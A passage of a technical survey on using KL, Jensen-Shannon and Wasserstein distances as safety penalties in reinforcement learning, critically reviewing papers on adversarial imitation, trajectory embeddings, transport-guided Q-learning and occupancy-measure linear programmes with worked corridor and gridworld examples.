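In a continuous space, two batches of sampled states almost never share a point, even when both come from the same policy. A discriminator with enough capacity could memorise the samples and separate them perfectly, even though the behaviours are identical. Ho and Ermon make a related point about exact matching. In a finite recording, most of the expert's occupancy measure is zero, and an agent that matched those zeros exactly would avoid every state the recording missed. The method still works because real discriminators are smooth and only partly trained. They give intermediate scores to states near the reference samples, which creates a slope for the agent to follow.

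Image generators have benefited from similar departures from the theory. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that log(1 − y) is nearly flat when the discriminator confidently rejects a generated image, and suggested that the generator maximise log y instead, which has a steep slope there. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) points out that the published experiments used this second version, which the Jensen-Shannon proof does not cover. It argues more broadly that a GAN can succeed without reducing any divergence at every step.

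The imitation experiments do not settle how much poor overlap matters. GAIL minimises Jensen-Shannon and worked on most of its tasks, so poor overlap clearly does not always prevent learning. But Xiao and colleagues plotted the learned rewards for the humanoid, which has 376 state dimensions, on a plane through the expert's data. GAIL's discriminator saturated when demonstrations were few and gave nearly constant rewards over most of the plane when there were more. Their own critic varied smoothly throughout. Many points on such a plane are postures no humanoid could reach, so the plot is better evidence about the two networks than about what an agent would encounter. The problem is probably milder for a safety penalty than for imitation, because the designer can start the agent from the base policy. The two distributions then overlap completely at first, and the penalty only has to measure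 a growing difference.

### When the slope limit is only approximate

Critics have a weakness of their own, and it matters more for safety than it did for images. A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes without forbidding them. Take the corridor as a continuous line, with the reference at 0, the agent at distance W and a critic of constant slope a. The critic maximises aW − κ(a − 1)², and the best slope is

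a = 1 + W/(2κ)

With κ = 10 and the agent ten cells away, the slope is 1.5 and the critic's estimate of the distance is 15. At one cell away, the slope is 1.05. This does not matter for an image generator, because multiplying its only objective by a constant does not change the direction of improvement. But a safety penalty is weighed against a task reward, so if the critic is 1.5 times too steep, the agent trains with 1.5 times the λ that the designer chose, and this factor changes as the agent moves. The error also depends on units. If each cell is a metre long and the designer records positions in centimetres, the same ten cells give W = 1,000 and a slope of 51, so the limit on the slope has almost no effect.

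Underestimating the distance is worse for safety than overestimating it. A critic that is clipped, too small or trained too little underestimates the distance, so the agent's penalty for drifting is too small. The guarantee from the previous section, that expected harm rises by at most L · W₁, holds for the exact distance but not for a critic's estimate of it. Errors are also hard to notice away from the samples. The gradient penalty checks the slope only on lines between agent states and reference states, and elsewhere the critic's values are largely arbitrary. An agent that explores somewhere new may therefore get a penalty unrelated to the true distance until the critic has been trained on the new states.

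Xiao and colleagues instead enforce the limit by comparing pairs of samples and penalising the critic whenever its values at two points differ by more than the ground cost between them. In the corridor with the agent at 10, their squared penalty lets the critic overshoot by 2ε, where ε is a small constant that sets how strict the limit is. The overshoot doesn't grow with the distance, so the effective λ is steadier. Because the method uses the ground cost explicitly, the designer can choose any ground cost that is a proper distance, including one that adds 100 for every move into or out of the cliff cell. Xiao and colleagues used Euclidean distance in their experiments.

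With the gradient penalty, the designer can't choose the ground cost. The penalty measures slope per unit of Euclidean distance between states, so the ground cost is always Euclidean. Yang and colleagues illustrate the harm with two states. The first is close to an expert state but has no path to it, and the second is further away but has a clear path. Euclidean distance ranks the first as better.

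Their remedy is to apply the same penalty in a different space. Before imitation begins, they train a network on a small set of random movements, about 1% of the amount the agent later collects, to predict which states lead to which others. The network assigns each state a list of numbers, and states that are a few steps apart tend to have similar lists. The critic takes these lists as input, with the Euclidean distance between them as the ground cost. With this change, agents reached expert-level performance on simulated robots from one or a few recordings of the expert's states, without its actions. As a safety penalty, this would handle walls better than hazards. A hot zone that the robot can easily enter and leave would still look close to the trusted path, though a ravine with no way out might well end up far from it if the random data included some falls.

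## Wasserstein penalties on features of whole trajectories

A hospital robot has to visit a ward, a washing station and a kitchen, which all open off one corridor. Robot A goes to the ward, washes, and then enters the kitchen. Robot B goes from the ward to the kitchen and washes afterwards. Both spend one step in each room and take the same actions in the same places, so without discounting their occupancy measures are identical and any distance between them is zero. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total variation between their state occupancies is still only about 0.0002.

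A summary of each trajectory can distinguish the two robots. Let φ(τ) be 1 if the robot enters the kitchen unwashed after the ward, and 0 otherwise. Every run of A maps to 0 and every run of B to 1, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of summaries is 1. The designer could instead add a variable "unwashed" to the state, which would make an occupancy penalty work again and is often simpler when she can name the hazard. In principle she could add any summary to the state this way, but if the summary is the whole path, the state becomes as long as the trajectory.

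### Attraction and repulsion

Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning*, turned such summaries into a training method. The designer chooses a function φ that maps each trajectory to a point in some feature space, and a ground cost between points. Running the policy many times gives a cloud of points with distribution P. A second distribution Q stays fixed, and the agent maximises

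E[R(τ)] + β W(P, Q),

where R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. A negative β attracts the policy to Q, so β = −1 corresponds to a penalty weight λ of 1. A positive β repels it. Q can come from an earlier policy or from anywhere else that supplies samples. As an example of attraction, Abdullah and colleagues imagine a small delivery vehicle that learns from a larger vehicle's good route over the same hills. For repulsion they imagine a telephone network whose operator wants backup policies that rely on different links.

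The earlier bound of L · W₁ on the rise in expected harm carries over to trajectories only if harm is a function of the feature φ. If φ records only where the robot ends up, A and B map to the same point even though B contaminates the kitchen. The distance between them is then zero, so the bound fails for every value of L.

### The algorithm

Abdullah and colleagues use a smoothed distance, which adds a charge for transport plans that differ from random pairing:

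W_ρ(P, Q) = min over plans Γ of Σ Γ(x, y) c(x, y) + ρ KL(Γ ‖ P⊗Q)

Here P⊗Q is the plan that pairs points at random, and ρ sets the amount of smoothing. Up to a constant, this equals the largest value, over all pairs of functions u and v, of

E[u(x)] + E[v(y)] − ρ E[exp((u(x) + v(y) − c(x, y))/ρ)].

The test functions u and v do the work of a Wasserstein critic. Instead of a slope limit, the exponential term imposes a steep charge wherever u(x) + v(y) exceeds the ground cost. Round i of training has five steps:

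1. Run the policy once and compute the feature x of the trajectory.
2. Draw a point y from Q.
3. Compute Z = exp((u(x) + v(y) − c(x, y))/ρ).
4. Change the policy's parameters in proportion to (R(τ) + βu(x) − βρZ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).
5. Add a smooth bump to u around x and one to v around y, with heights proportional to (1 − Z)/√i.

Once u and v are optimal, Z is how many times more often the optimal plan pairs x with y than random pairing would. Z then averages 1, so the updates to u and v cancel out. Before that, a pair raises both u and v if its Z is below 1, and lowers them if u(x) + v(y) exceeds the ground cost.

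Step 4 gives the whole trajectory one score and credits every action in it equally. That suits a feature like "entered the kitchen unwashed", which doesn't divide obviously among steps, but the signal is noisier than a separate penalty for each step. Abdullah and colleagues write the training problem as a joint maximisation over the policy and the test functions, which is correct only for repulsion. For attraction, the training is adversarial, as in a GAN. The five steps work in both cases because the bumps do not depend on β.

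### Hills and two goals

The attraction experiment used a 7 × 10 grid of hills. The agent travelled from one corner to the opposite one, and each move cost 1 plus the height of the cell it entered. The feature was the share of the trajectory spent in each cell, and Q put all its probability on the best route, which costs 15. Abdullah and colleagues compared β = −1 with β = 0 over 12,000 episodes, with time limits of 30, 40 and 50 steps and five runs of each setting. Agents trained with β = −1 often found a route at or near the optimum, while those trained with β = 0 often did not.

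This is weak evidence for a safety penalty, because the reference was already the solution to the task. The reward and penalty therefore never conflicted, and a safety penalty matters when they do. The task also didn't need optimal transport. When Q is a single point, only one transport plan exists, so the distance is the average ground cost from each trajectory's feature to that point. A designer could subtract that cost from the reward at the end of each episode, without using test functions.

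The feature also discards order, so it would give robots A and B the same point. If the ground cost compares the shares cell by cell, as Euclidean distance does, it also ignores how far apart the cells are on the map. A route that runs one row away from the reference and shares no cells with it then counts as just as far from the reference as an equally long route on the other side of the hills.

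In the repulsion experiment, two policies each moved a particle on a plane with two goals. The reward was higher the closer the particle came to the nearest goal. Each policy was repelled from the other rather than from a fixed Q, and the feature was the particle's horizontal position. Each iteration used 100 runs of each policy. By iteration 15, before either policy had settled on a direction, the test functions already favoured separating them. After about 100 iterations, the policies had settled on different goals.

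### Scoring behaviours

The sums of bumps grow longer with each round, and evaluating u alone would take about 72 million bump evaluations over 12,000 rounds. Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) replaced the sums with random features in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*. They wrote each test function as a weighted sum of m cosines with random frequencies and phases, and trained only the m weights. They used 100 cosines in some experiments and 1,000 in others.

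They also proposed a menu of features, which they call behavioural embeddings. The table applies it to the two hospital robots.

| Feature of the trajectory | What it records | Separates A from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Outcome | No |
| Number of visits to each state | Time spent | No |
| All actions in order | Order and timing of choices | Yes |
| All states in order | Order and timing of visits | Yes |
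| Total reward | Overall success | Only if order affects reward |
| Reward still to come at each step | Timing of success | Yes, if washing and the kitchen pay differently |

Pacchiano and colleagues argue that KL divergence does not suit features of whole trajectories, because many trajectories can share one feature, whose probability then has no explicit formula. Discriminators weaken this argument because they can estimate the density ratio in KL from samples alone. The freedom to choose a ground cost seems the better reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance.

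The first algorithm, behaviour-guided policy gradient, is a version of trust region policy optimisation that replaces the KL limit on each update with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new policies' behaviours. On six simulated control tasks with five random seeds each, it beat the KL version every time. It also reached 90% of the best reward 1.8 to 4.8 times faster than an earlier method that approximates the Wasserstein distance with particles. On the pendulum task, it took 777 seconds instead of 3,720. The KL comparison may have slightly favoured the new method, which had three candidate penalty weights while the KL version had only one threshold.

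These experiments represented behaviour by the list of actions, and the distance reduces to the distance between action distributions, averaged over states. The penalty is therefore still on actions, though it accounts for how different they are from each other, and the stairwell example applies to it too. The reference was the previous version of the policy, which makes the penalty a trust region. It limits how far the agent drifts in one update, but a hundred small updates in the same direction can still move it far from anything a person has approved.

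The theory in the same paper is more relevant to safety penalties. It uses visit counts as the feature and the sum of absolute differences as the ground cost. The average distance between count vectors is at least the distance between their averages, so W is at least the total absolute difference in expected visits. Therefore, in episodes of fixed length with a per-step cost between 0 and G, the expected total cost can rise by at most G · W/2. Pacchiano and colleagues use the same inequality to bound how far a new policy's true reward can fall below the estimate made from the old policy's data.

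Their second algorithm, behaviour-guided evolution strategies, makes random changes to the policy's parameters and favours those that raise the reward and lead to new behaviour. They tested it on a particle and a four-legged robot, each with a wall between it and the goal, so that moving straight ahead raised the reward at first but then left it stuck at the wall. It was the only method that reached the goal in both settings. For the particle, the final state and the reward still to come both worked as features, but the list of all states failed, even though it contains the most information. On a swimming task, penalties based on KL, Jensen-Shannon, total variation and Hellinger distance (another f-divergence) made no difference, and only the Wasserstein version escaped a poor solution.

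### Ground costs for trajectories

The hospital robot example suggests one reason why a full list of states can be a poor feature. Suppose the ground cost counts the steps at which two seven-step trajectories are in different rooms. A and B differ at two steps. If A waits one step in the corridor before setting off, its trajectory differs from its usual one at six steps. The ground cost is therefore three times as high for the harmless delay as for the contaminated kitchen.

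Later work on imitation found a partial remedy. Zhu and colleagues describe TemporalOT (2024), which treats each trajectory as an unordered collection of states but lets the transport plan match two states only if they occur at nearly the same time. With a tolerance of one step, the penalty is zero for the delay and still two for the swapped rooms. With a tolerance of two steps, the penalty for the swap also falls to zero, because the kitchen visits are two steps apart. The tolerance therefore has to be at least as long as harmless delays and shorter than dangerous reorderings, so the designer needs to know roughly how long both are.

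Smoothing can distort the ground cost too. Suppose trusted runs pass a pillar one metre to the left half the time and one metre to the right otherwise, and the ground cost is the squared difference in sideways position, the form Pacchiano and colleagues used for their particle. Without smoothing, an agent that copies this mixture has a distance of 0, and an agent that always drives down the middle and hits the pillar has a distance of 1. With ρ = 2, the distance rises to 1.13 for the exact copy but stays at 1 for the agent that hits the pillar. Strong smoothing pushes the transport plan towards pairing runs at random, and under random pairing the middle has the smallest average squared difference from the trusted runs. Zhu and colleagues recommend subtracting half of each distribution's smoothed distance to itself, which here returns the exact copy to 0 and gives the agent that hits the pillar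 a distance of 0.43.

### Counting steps instead of metres

Durugkar, Tec and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, went back to comparing distributions of state visits but changed the ground distance. Their distance from state s to state g is the expected number of steps an agent following the current policy takes to first reach g from s. Two cells on either side of a wall are therefore far apart despite being close in Euclidean distance. The number of steps can also differ by direction, as on a one-way street.

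They applied it to reaching a goal, so the reference puts all its mass on g and the Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps to the goal over the states the agent visits. Nobody has to know the step counts in advance. A critic f, trained to be high at the goal and low where the agent goes, pays a penalty whenever its value changes by more than 1 between consecutive states:

(max(|f(s) − f(s′)| − 1, 0))²

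In a gridworld with the goal inside a walled room, the agent found the doorway after 100 updates. None of the other methods tested did so, even with up to five times as much training. The learned reward sped up learning on three of four simulated robot-arm tasks, tested with six random seeds. On the fourth, sliding an object to a target, even a reward based on the true distance did not help much.

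The distance penalizes variation in arrival time. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always arrives in 10 steps has a distance of 4.1, while one that arrives in 5 or 15 steps with equal chance has a distance of 4.6, though both average 10 steps. Under an ordinary discounted reward for arrival, the second agent scores higher.

The useful measure of danger is the number of steps back to the reference. In the corridor with a cliff in cell 1, the agent at the bottom of the ravine can never return, so its distance is infinite, while the agent in cell 10 is ten steps away. Counting steps therefore ranks the ravine as more dangerous than cell 10 without needing a list of hazards, provided the count assumes the agent takes the quickest route back. Under its own policy, the agent in cell 10 stays there forever, so its distance would also be infinite.

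However, the learned critic loses this advantage because its penalty uses an absolute value. One recorded fall from cell 0 into the ravine pushes the critic's values at the two places to within 1 of each other, so the ravine appears to be a single step from safety. Penalising only increases in f from one state to the next would fix this, but the value at the bottom could then drop without limit and would need a floor. The critic would still need some recorded falls to learn from.

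Even an exact step count measures only how hard it is to return, which is one kind of danger. Stepping into a busy road is dangerous even though a robot can be back out in two steps, and handing over a parcel is usually harmless even though it is irreversible. Step counts therefore track danger better than Euclidean distance when the danger comes from walls, dead ends and permanent losses, but no better when the agent can leave a hazard as easily as it entered.

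### What later work kept

None of these three papers tested safety. Pacchiano and colleagues refer to "obvious applications to safety" and suggest repelling agents from dangerous behaviour, but they measured reward and learning speed. Durugkar and colleagues mention safety only in a closing remark on reward design.

Later researchers mostly adopted the parts that help agents learn. According to Zhu and colleagues, several groups built trust regions from Wasserstein distances between action distributions, including Song and colleagues (2023), who derived explicit updates for finite sets of actions. A 2025 method by Pfau and colleagues derives its update from Wasserstein geometry but limits the size of each update with a KL penalty. PW-DICE (2024), which imitates recorded experts without further interaction with the environment, again uses a learned cost that reflects which states can reach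 which others. It computes the transport plan directly instead of training a critic, so it can use any ground cost. Zhu and colleagues still list large-scale transport between whole trajectories as an open problem.

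## Q-learning steered towards a map of safe states

A designer can use a Wasserstein distance for safety by asking an expert which states are safe and penalising the agent when its visits depart from the expert's map. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory* (Baheri, 2023) proposed this for Q-learning, an algorithm that suits small worlds such as grids. Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

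The map gives safer states more weight and serves as the reference distribution. (Baheri calls it a "risk distribution", although the riskiest states get the least weight.) The penalty compares it with the policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, without discounting. The ground cost is the squared Euclidean distance, so moving mass two cells has four times the transport cost of moving it one cell. The objective is the usual expected reward minus λ times the transport cost.

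### Two update rules with opposite signs

Baheri puts the penalty inside the Q-learning update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) − λ C(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Baheri defines C(s) as the transport cost between the whole stationary distribution and the whole map, so it is the same in every state, despite the notation. Zhu and colleagues also note that the paper gives no way to divide it among states. Like the constants in GAIL's reward, this constant affects the best policy only if episodes can end early, in which case it penalizes each additional step.

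The paper has four theorems and no experiments. One theorem states that the policy with the smallest distance to the map is "safer", which is true by definition because "safer" here means having a distribution closer to the map. A more useful theorem shows that raising λ never moves the best policy further from the map. The last theorem, which claims that a policy closest to the map also spends the most time in states close to the map, is false. Suppose a corridor has three cells, with half the map's weight in cell 1, half in cell 3 and none in cell 2. The agent starts at either end with equal probability and may stay there. If it stays put, its distribution matches the map exactly. An agent always in cell 2 would have a transport cost of 1 from the map, while an agent always in cell 1 or always in cell 3 would have a cost of 2. Cell 2 is therefore the state closest to the map by the theorem's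 own measure, but the policy closest to the map never enters it.

Shahrooei and Baheri (2024), in *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning*, replaced the single number with one for each pair of states. If Γ is the best transport plan from the stationary distribution to the map, then

C(s, s′) = Γ(s, s′) · ‖s − s′‖²

is the part of the total cost that comes from moving mass from s to s′. Their update adds this term:

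Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) + β C(s, s′)]

Here r is the reward for the step and β serves as the penalty weight. The sign changes because C measures something different in each paper. Baheri's C measures how far the agent is from the map, so the update subtracts it as a penalty. In the later paper, a large C(s, s′) means that the agent spends too much time in s and too little in s′, so a step from s to s′ earns a bonus.

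The agent can receive each bonus only once per episode. After the agent moves from s to s′, the algorithm sets C(s, s′) to zero, because otherwise the agent could go back and forth between two cells and collect the same bonus repeatedly. At the end of the episode, the algorithm recalculates the stationary distribution for the updated policy and solves for a new plan, which restores the bonuses at new values. The first episode has no bonuses because there is no plan yet.

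If a task ends at a goal and the agent is treated as staying there forever, every policy that reliably reaches the goal has the same stationary distribution, with all the probability at the goal. The distance is then the same for safe and dangerous routes. Restarting the agent after each episode avoids this. Calculating the distribution from a policy also requires a model of the environment, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't use, but counting visits gives an estimate.

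### A corridor with three cells

Suppose the agent divides its time among three cells in the proportions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the expert's map is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so cell 3 is the safest. The best plan matches the mass in order from left to right. It leaves 0.1 in cell 1 and 0.1 in cell 3, and moves the rest:

| Move | Mass | Squared distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
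| Cell 1 to cell 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.8 | | 1.4 |

The agent receives 0.3β for stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 and another 0.3β for stepping from cell 2 to cell 3. It never receives the remaining 0.8β, more than half of the total, because it can move only one cell at a time and so cannot step directly from cell 1 to cell 3.

The loss is worse over longer distances. In the eleven-cell corridor used earlier, suppose the agent spends all its time in cell 10 and the map puts all its weight in cell 0. The plan is then a single jump with a cost of 100. No single step can make that jump, so every available bonus is zero when the agent is furthest from the map.

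The derivative-as-reward recipe avoids this problem by using the rate at which the total cost rises as the agent spends more time in a given cell. For the three cells, these rates are 4, 1 and 0, up to a constant. The rate for cell 1 is 4 because the map has no room left in cells 1 and 2, so the extra mass has to go to cell 3. Moving 0.1 of the agent's time from cell 1 to cell 2 should therefore lower the cost by 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3, and solving the problem again confirms that it falls from 1.4 to 1.1.

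Zhu and colleagues describe a third possibility from imitation learning: methods that penalise each state by the cost of moving its own mass under the optimal transport plan. The table compares all four signals without the weights λ and β.

| Signal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri: penalty per step | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Shahrooei and Baheri: bonus | 0.3 for moving to cell 2 | 0.3 for moving to cell 3 | 0 |
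| Average cost of moving the cell's mass, per visit | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Derivative: penalty per step | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows both include the jump. They differ because some of the mass now in cell 1 can stay there or move only one cell, while any additional mass would have to move the full distance.

The bonus also rewards movement, whereas the distance depends on where the agent spends its time. Suppose one agent walks from cell 1 to cell 3 and stays there, and another walks to cell 3, returns to cell 1 and stays there for the rest of a long episode. Both receive 0.6β. The derivative penalizes the second agent by 4λ for every step it spends in cell 1.

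### The gridworld test

Shahrooei and Baheri tested their rule on a 15 × 15 grid with obstacles, where the agent could move in four directions. The reward was −1 for an ordinary move, −10 for hitting an obstacle and 10 for reaching the goal. Each cell had a safety weight of 1, minus 0.3 for each border or obstacle next to it, except the goal, which had a weight of 1. They compared the new rule with plain Q-learning over 500 episodes and five random seeds. The agents with the transport term hit obstacles about 30% less often on average, and their returns settled about 150 episodes sooner. Their episodes also became shorter more quickly.

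The return curves are not a fair comparison, as the paper partly acknowledges. The new method's return includes the transport term, which is never negative, so its curve would be higher even if both agents behaved identically. The collision counts and episode lengths don't have this problem.

The map may have reduced collisions by helping the agent find the goal sooner, rather than by making it more careful. The count covers all of training, including early episodes in which an untrained agent can wander for thousands of steps, and an agent that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to hit anything. Collisions per step would be more informative. Both agents also received a penalty of 10 for each collision, so either would have learned to avoid obstacles without the map.

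The transport term may have helped mainly by encouraging exploration. Most cells in the open have the same weight, so the map is nearly uniform, and the plan sends mass from cells the agent visits often to cells it rarely visits. Rewarding an agent for entering rarely visited cells is a common way to make it explore, and it would help the agent find the goal whether or not the map described real danger. Repeating the experiment with a perfectly uniform map would test this explanation.

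The weights as described aren't a probability distribution either. On an empty 15 × 15 grid they would add up to about 207, and no transport plan can match them to a distribution that adds up to 1. Dividing each weight by the sum would fix this, giving an open cell about 0.48% and a cell beside one wall about 0.34%. To match the map, the agent would then have to spread its visits over the entire grid and spend 70% as much time in each cell beside one wall as in each open cell, but the shortest route between opposite corners of an empty grid passes through only 29 of the 225 cells.

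The only baseline is plain Q-learning, which gets no information from the expert. An agent with a map of the obstacles ought to beat one without it, so the test doesn't show that optimal transport is a good way to use the map. A simple alternative would be to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each border or obstacle next to the agent. This would use the same expert knowledge without computing a transport plan, which Shahrooei and Baheri call a significant computational burden. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* makes a harder comparison, against standard safe reinforcement learning methods. It uses optimal transport to construct worst-case state transitions for training, and Shahrooei and Baheri credit it with better safety than those methods in continuous control.

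### When the map misleads

A map of safety weights doesn't quite suit a distance, because the expert means that cell 3 is safer than cell 2, while the Wasserstein distance treats the weights as target shares of the agent's time. Suppose an agent spends all its time in cell 3, the safest cell. To match the map (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), it would have to move 0.3 of its mass to cell 2 and 0.1 to cell 1, which gives a distance of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The safest possible agent is therefore half as far from the map as the agent that spends most of its time in the least safe cell. The bonus is also wrong, because the agent now receives 0.3β for stepping from cell 3 into cell 2.

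A looser form of transport can fix this. Zhu and colleagues use an "incomplete" version to learn from recorded data of mixed quality. All the source mass must still move, but each target point may take up to w times its share. Applied to the map with w = 2, cell 3 can hold all the mass, so the agent that never leaves it has a distance of 0. The original agent's distance falls from 1.4 to 0.5, and the plan no longer moves mass from cell 1 to cell 3. However, w needs to be chosen with some care, because at w = 10 each of the three cells can hold all the mass and the distance is zero for every policy.

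Errors by the expert are harder to repair. If the floor of cell 3 is about to give way and nobody knows, the exact penalty and the bonus both lead the agent onto it. Zhu and colleagues warn that a poor map can push learning in the wrong direction. With a squared ground cost, the effect of a mistake also grows with its distance from the agent. Suppose the agent and the map both put all their weight on cell 0 of the eleven-cell corridor, and the expert then moves 1% of the map's weight to cell 10 by mistake. The transport cost rises from 0 to 0.01 × 10² = 1, the same as if the map were right and the agent had spent all its time in cell 1.

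Shahrooei and Baheri accept that an accurate map is hard to define and obtain in a complex environment. They suggest learning it during training, perhaps from human feedback. The method's main advantage is that the agent has information about dangers before it encounters them. Learning the map during training would weaken this advantage unless the feedback came before any accidents.

### Penalising unsettled values

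*Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2025) drops the map of safe states and redefines safety as "taking actions with more predictable consequences". Its algorithm builds on SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next rather than the value of the best available action.

In each state, the algorithm turns the current Q-values into a distribution q over actions. It builds a second distribution p from the most recent target for each action, meaning the reward plus the discounted next value that the agent saw when it last tried that action. It then finds the transport plan from q to p and gives each action an uncertainty score:

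U(s, a) = |mass leaving a − mass arriving at a| / W(q, p)

Apart from occasional random moves, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) − β U(s, a). In the paper's example, four actions have Q-values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and U-scores of 0.21, 0.37, 0.78 and 0.62. Plain SARSA picks the fourth action. With β = 0.5, the fourth drops to about 0.09 and the second to about 0.11, so the new algorithm picks the second.

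The score is simpler than it looks. Whatever the plan, the mass leaving an action minus the mass arriving there equals q(a) − p(a). All the experiments use a ground cost of 1 between any two different actions, which makes W the total variation between q and p, apart from a little smoothing. Therefore

U(s, a) = 2 |q(a) − p(a)| / Σ |q(b) − p(b)|,

where the sum runs over all actions b. A program could compute this by subtraction, without solving a transport problem.

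This form also shows a weakness in the penalty, which doesn't depend on the size of the shift. Dividing by W leaves only how the shift is divided among the actions, so the scores in any state add up to 2 (1.98 in the example). Even when every value in a state has almost settled, the action responsible for most of the tiny change still gets a large penalty. In a state with only two actions, one action's loss equals the other's gain, so both always score 1 and the penalty has no effect on the choice.

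Shahrooei and Baheri prove that for large enough β the agent visits unsafe states less often in the long run than an agent that ignores the score. The proof assumes that actions likely to lead to unsafe states have scores above some threshold and that all other actions have scores below it. This is at least plausible in their setting, where unsafe states are random by definition, but it can fail when harm is predictable. For example, a warehouse robot rewarded only for speed gets the same good result every time it rushes past a person, so its value estimates settle, its score can stay low, and nothing in the algorithm discourages the rushing. The method also has no reference distribution and compares the agent's estimates only with one another, so it can't detect that the robot has drifted away from trusted behaviour.

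The hazards in the three experiments suit the paper's definition of safety. In the first, a 10 × 10 grid contains slippery cells with random rewards between −12 and 10. If all values in that range are equally likely, slippery cells give an average reward of −1, the same as normal cells, and differ only in being unpredictable. The new agent visited these cells less often than SARSA or Q-learning did. This is a success by the paper's definition, but a designer who cared only about average harm would have no reason to want it.

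The second task has a cliff, with traps that force the agent down towards it. Falling brings a penalty of 49 and reaching the goal brings a reward of 101. In the third task, a rover crosses terrain with obstacles that it can't see directly. When it is beside an obstacle, it identifies the exact location with a probability of 0.6. The table gives average failures, meaning falls or collisions, from a version of the paper that calls the method "risk-averse SARSA". The rover's baseline is a variant of SARSA that spreads each update over recent steps.

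| Task | SARSA | Q-learning | With uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 10 × 7, low uncertainty | 72.7 | 61.5 | 21.7 |
| Cliff, 10 × 7, high uncertainty | 196.9 | 77.6 | 30.1 |
| Cliff, 30 × 21, high uncertainty | 523.6 | 362.7 | 196.5 |
| Rover, 10 × 10, low uncertainty | 2,806 | n/a | 2,663 |
| Rover, 10 × 10, high uncertainty | 9,039 | n/a | 8,948 |
| Rover, 30 × 30, high uncertainty | 30,027 | n/a | 30,027 |

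The cliff results are the best evidence in the three papers that a transport-based score can reduce accidents. In the first row, the score cut failures by 70% compared with SARSA and 65% compared with Q-learning. (The accompanying text gives 35% and 30%, which doesn't fit the counts.) The agent's average return was also higher, at 88 against 72 for SARSA and 75 for Q-learning. But the task reward already penalizes the cliff, so the experiment doesn't test whether the score helps an agent avoid dangers missing from the reward.

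The rover's failures fell by 5% with low uncertainty and by 1% with high uncertainty, where the average return was also slightly worse. On the largest map, failures did not fall. Shahrooei and Baheri attribute these weak results to different states that produce similar observations. The agent then mixes the values of safe and dangerous places in one table entry, and the score can no longer separate an unpredictable action from a place the rover has failed to recognise.

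## Penalties and hard limits on long-run state visits

In Q-learning, the agent chooses one action at a time, so the designer has to turn the expert's map into bonuses for single steps. If she knows how the environment works, she can avoid this conversion by first choosing how often the agent should visit each state in the long run, then finding the policy that produces those visits.

### Control as a linear programme

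The unknowns are the shares of time μ(s, a), one for each state-action pair. The problem is to

maximise Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) in every state s, and μ(s, a) ≥ 0

The equation is the balance condition from the first section. Any μ that satisfies it belongs to a policy, which the designer finds by dividing μ(s, a) by the total time spent in s. The objective and constraints are linear in μ, so standard software can solve the problem as a linear programme.

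The occupancy measures that satisfy the constraints form a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid that contains the straight line between any two of its points. With γ = 0.99, the robot from the stairwell example spends 49.7% of its time in the stairwell under the 1% policy and 66.4% under the 2% policy. If the robot tosses a coin at the start of each episode and follows one policy throughout, it spends 58.1% of its time there, halfway between the two. A single policy with a probability of 1.4% has the same occupancy measure. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would instead give 1.5% and a share of 59.8%, which is above the halfway point. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses the same convexity for continuous states and actions.

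Limiting expected cost to at most b adds one linear inequality, Σ μ g ≤ b, where μ is the occupancy measure and g is the cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the occupancy measures within such limits still form a convex polytope, so a designer can solve the constrained problem with the same software as the unconstrained one.

### Why the best policy may be random

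A linear objective has a maximum at a corner of the polytope, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. Adding a distance penalty can move the maximum inside the polytope, where the policy has to randomise. Any local maximum of the penalised objective is still a global maximum, because the f-divergences and Wasserstein distances are convex in μ, meaning that an equal mixture of two occupancy measures is no farther from the reference than the two are on average.

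In the earlier two-state example, the best agent under a KL penalty spent 17% of its time in the hazard. No fixed reward makes 17% the only optimal share. If the hazard gives more reward than the other state, the best agent is always in it, and if the hazard gives less, the best agent never enters. If both give the same reward, every split is equally good, including 100% of the time in the hazard.

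*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed rewards cannot, in general, express convex goals of this kind. It recasts the problem as a game in which one player sets the cost of each state and action and the other trains a policy against those costs. GAIL has the same structure, alternating between discriminator and policy. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of later states, no longer applies to such goals, because the penalty for one more visit depends on all the other visits.

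### Caution

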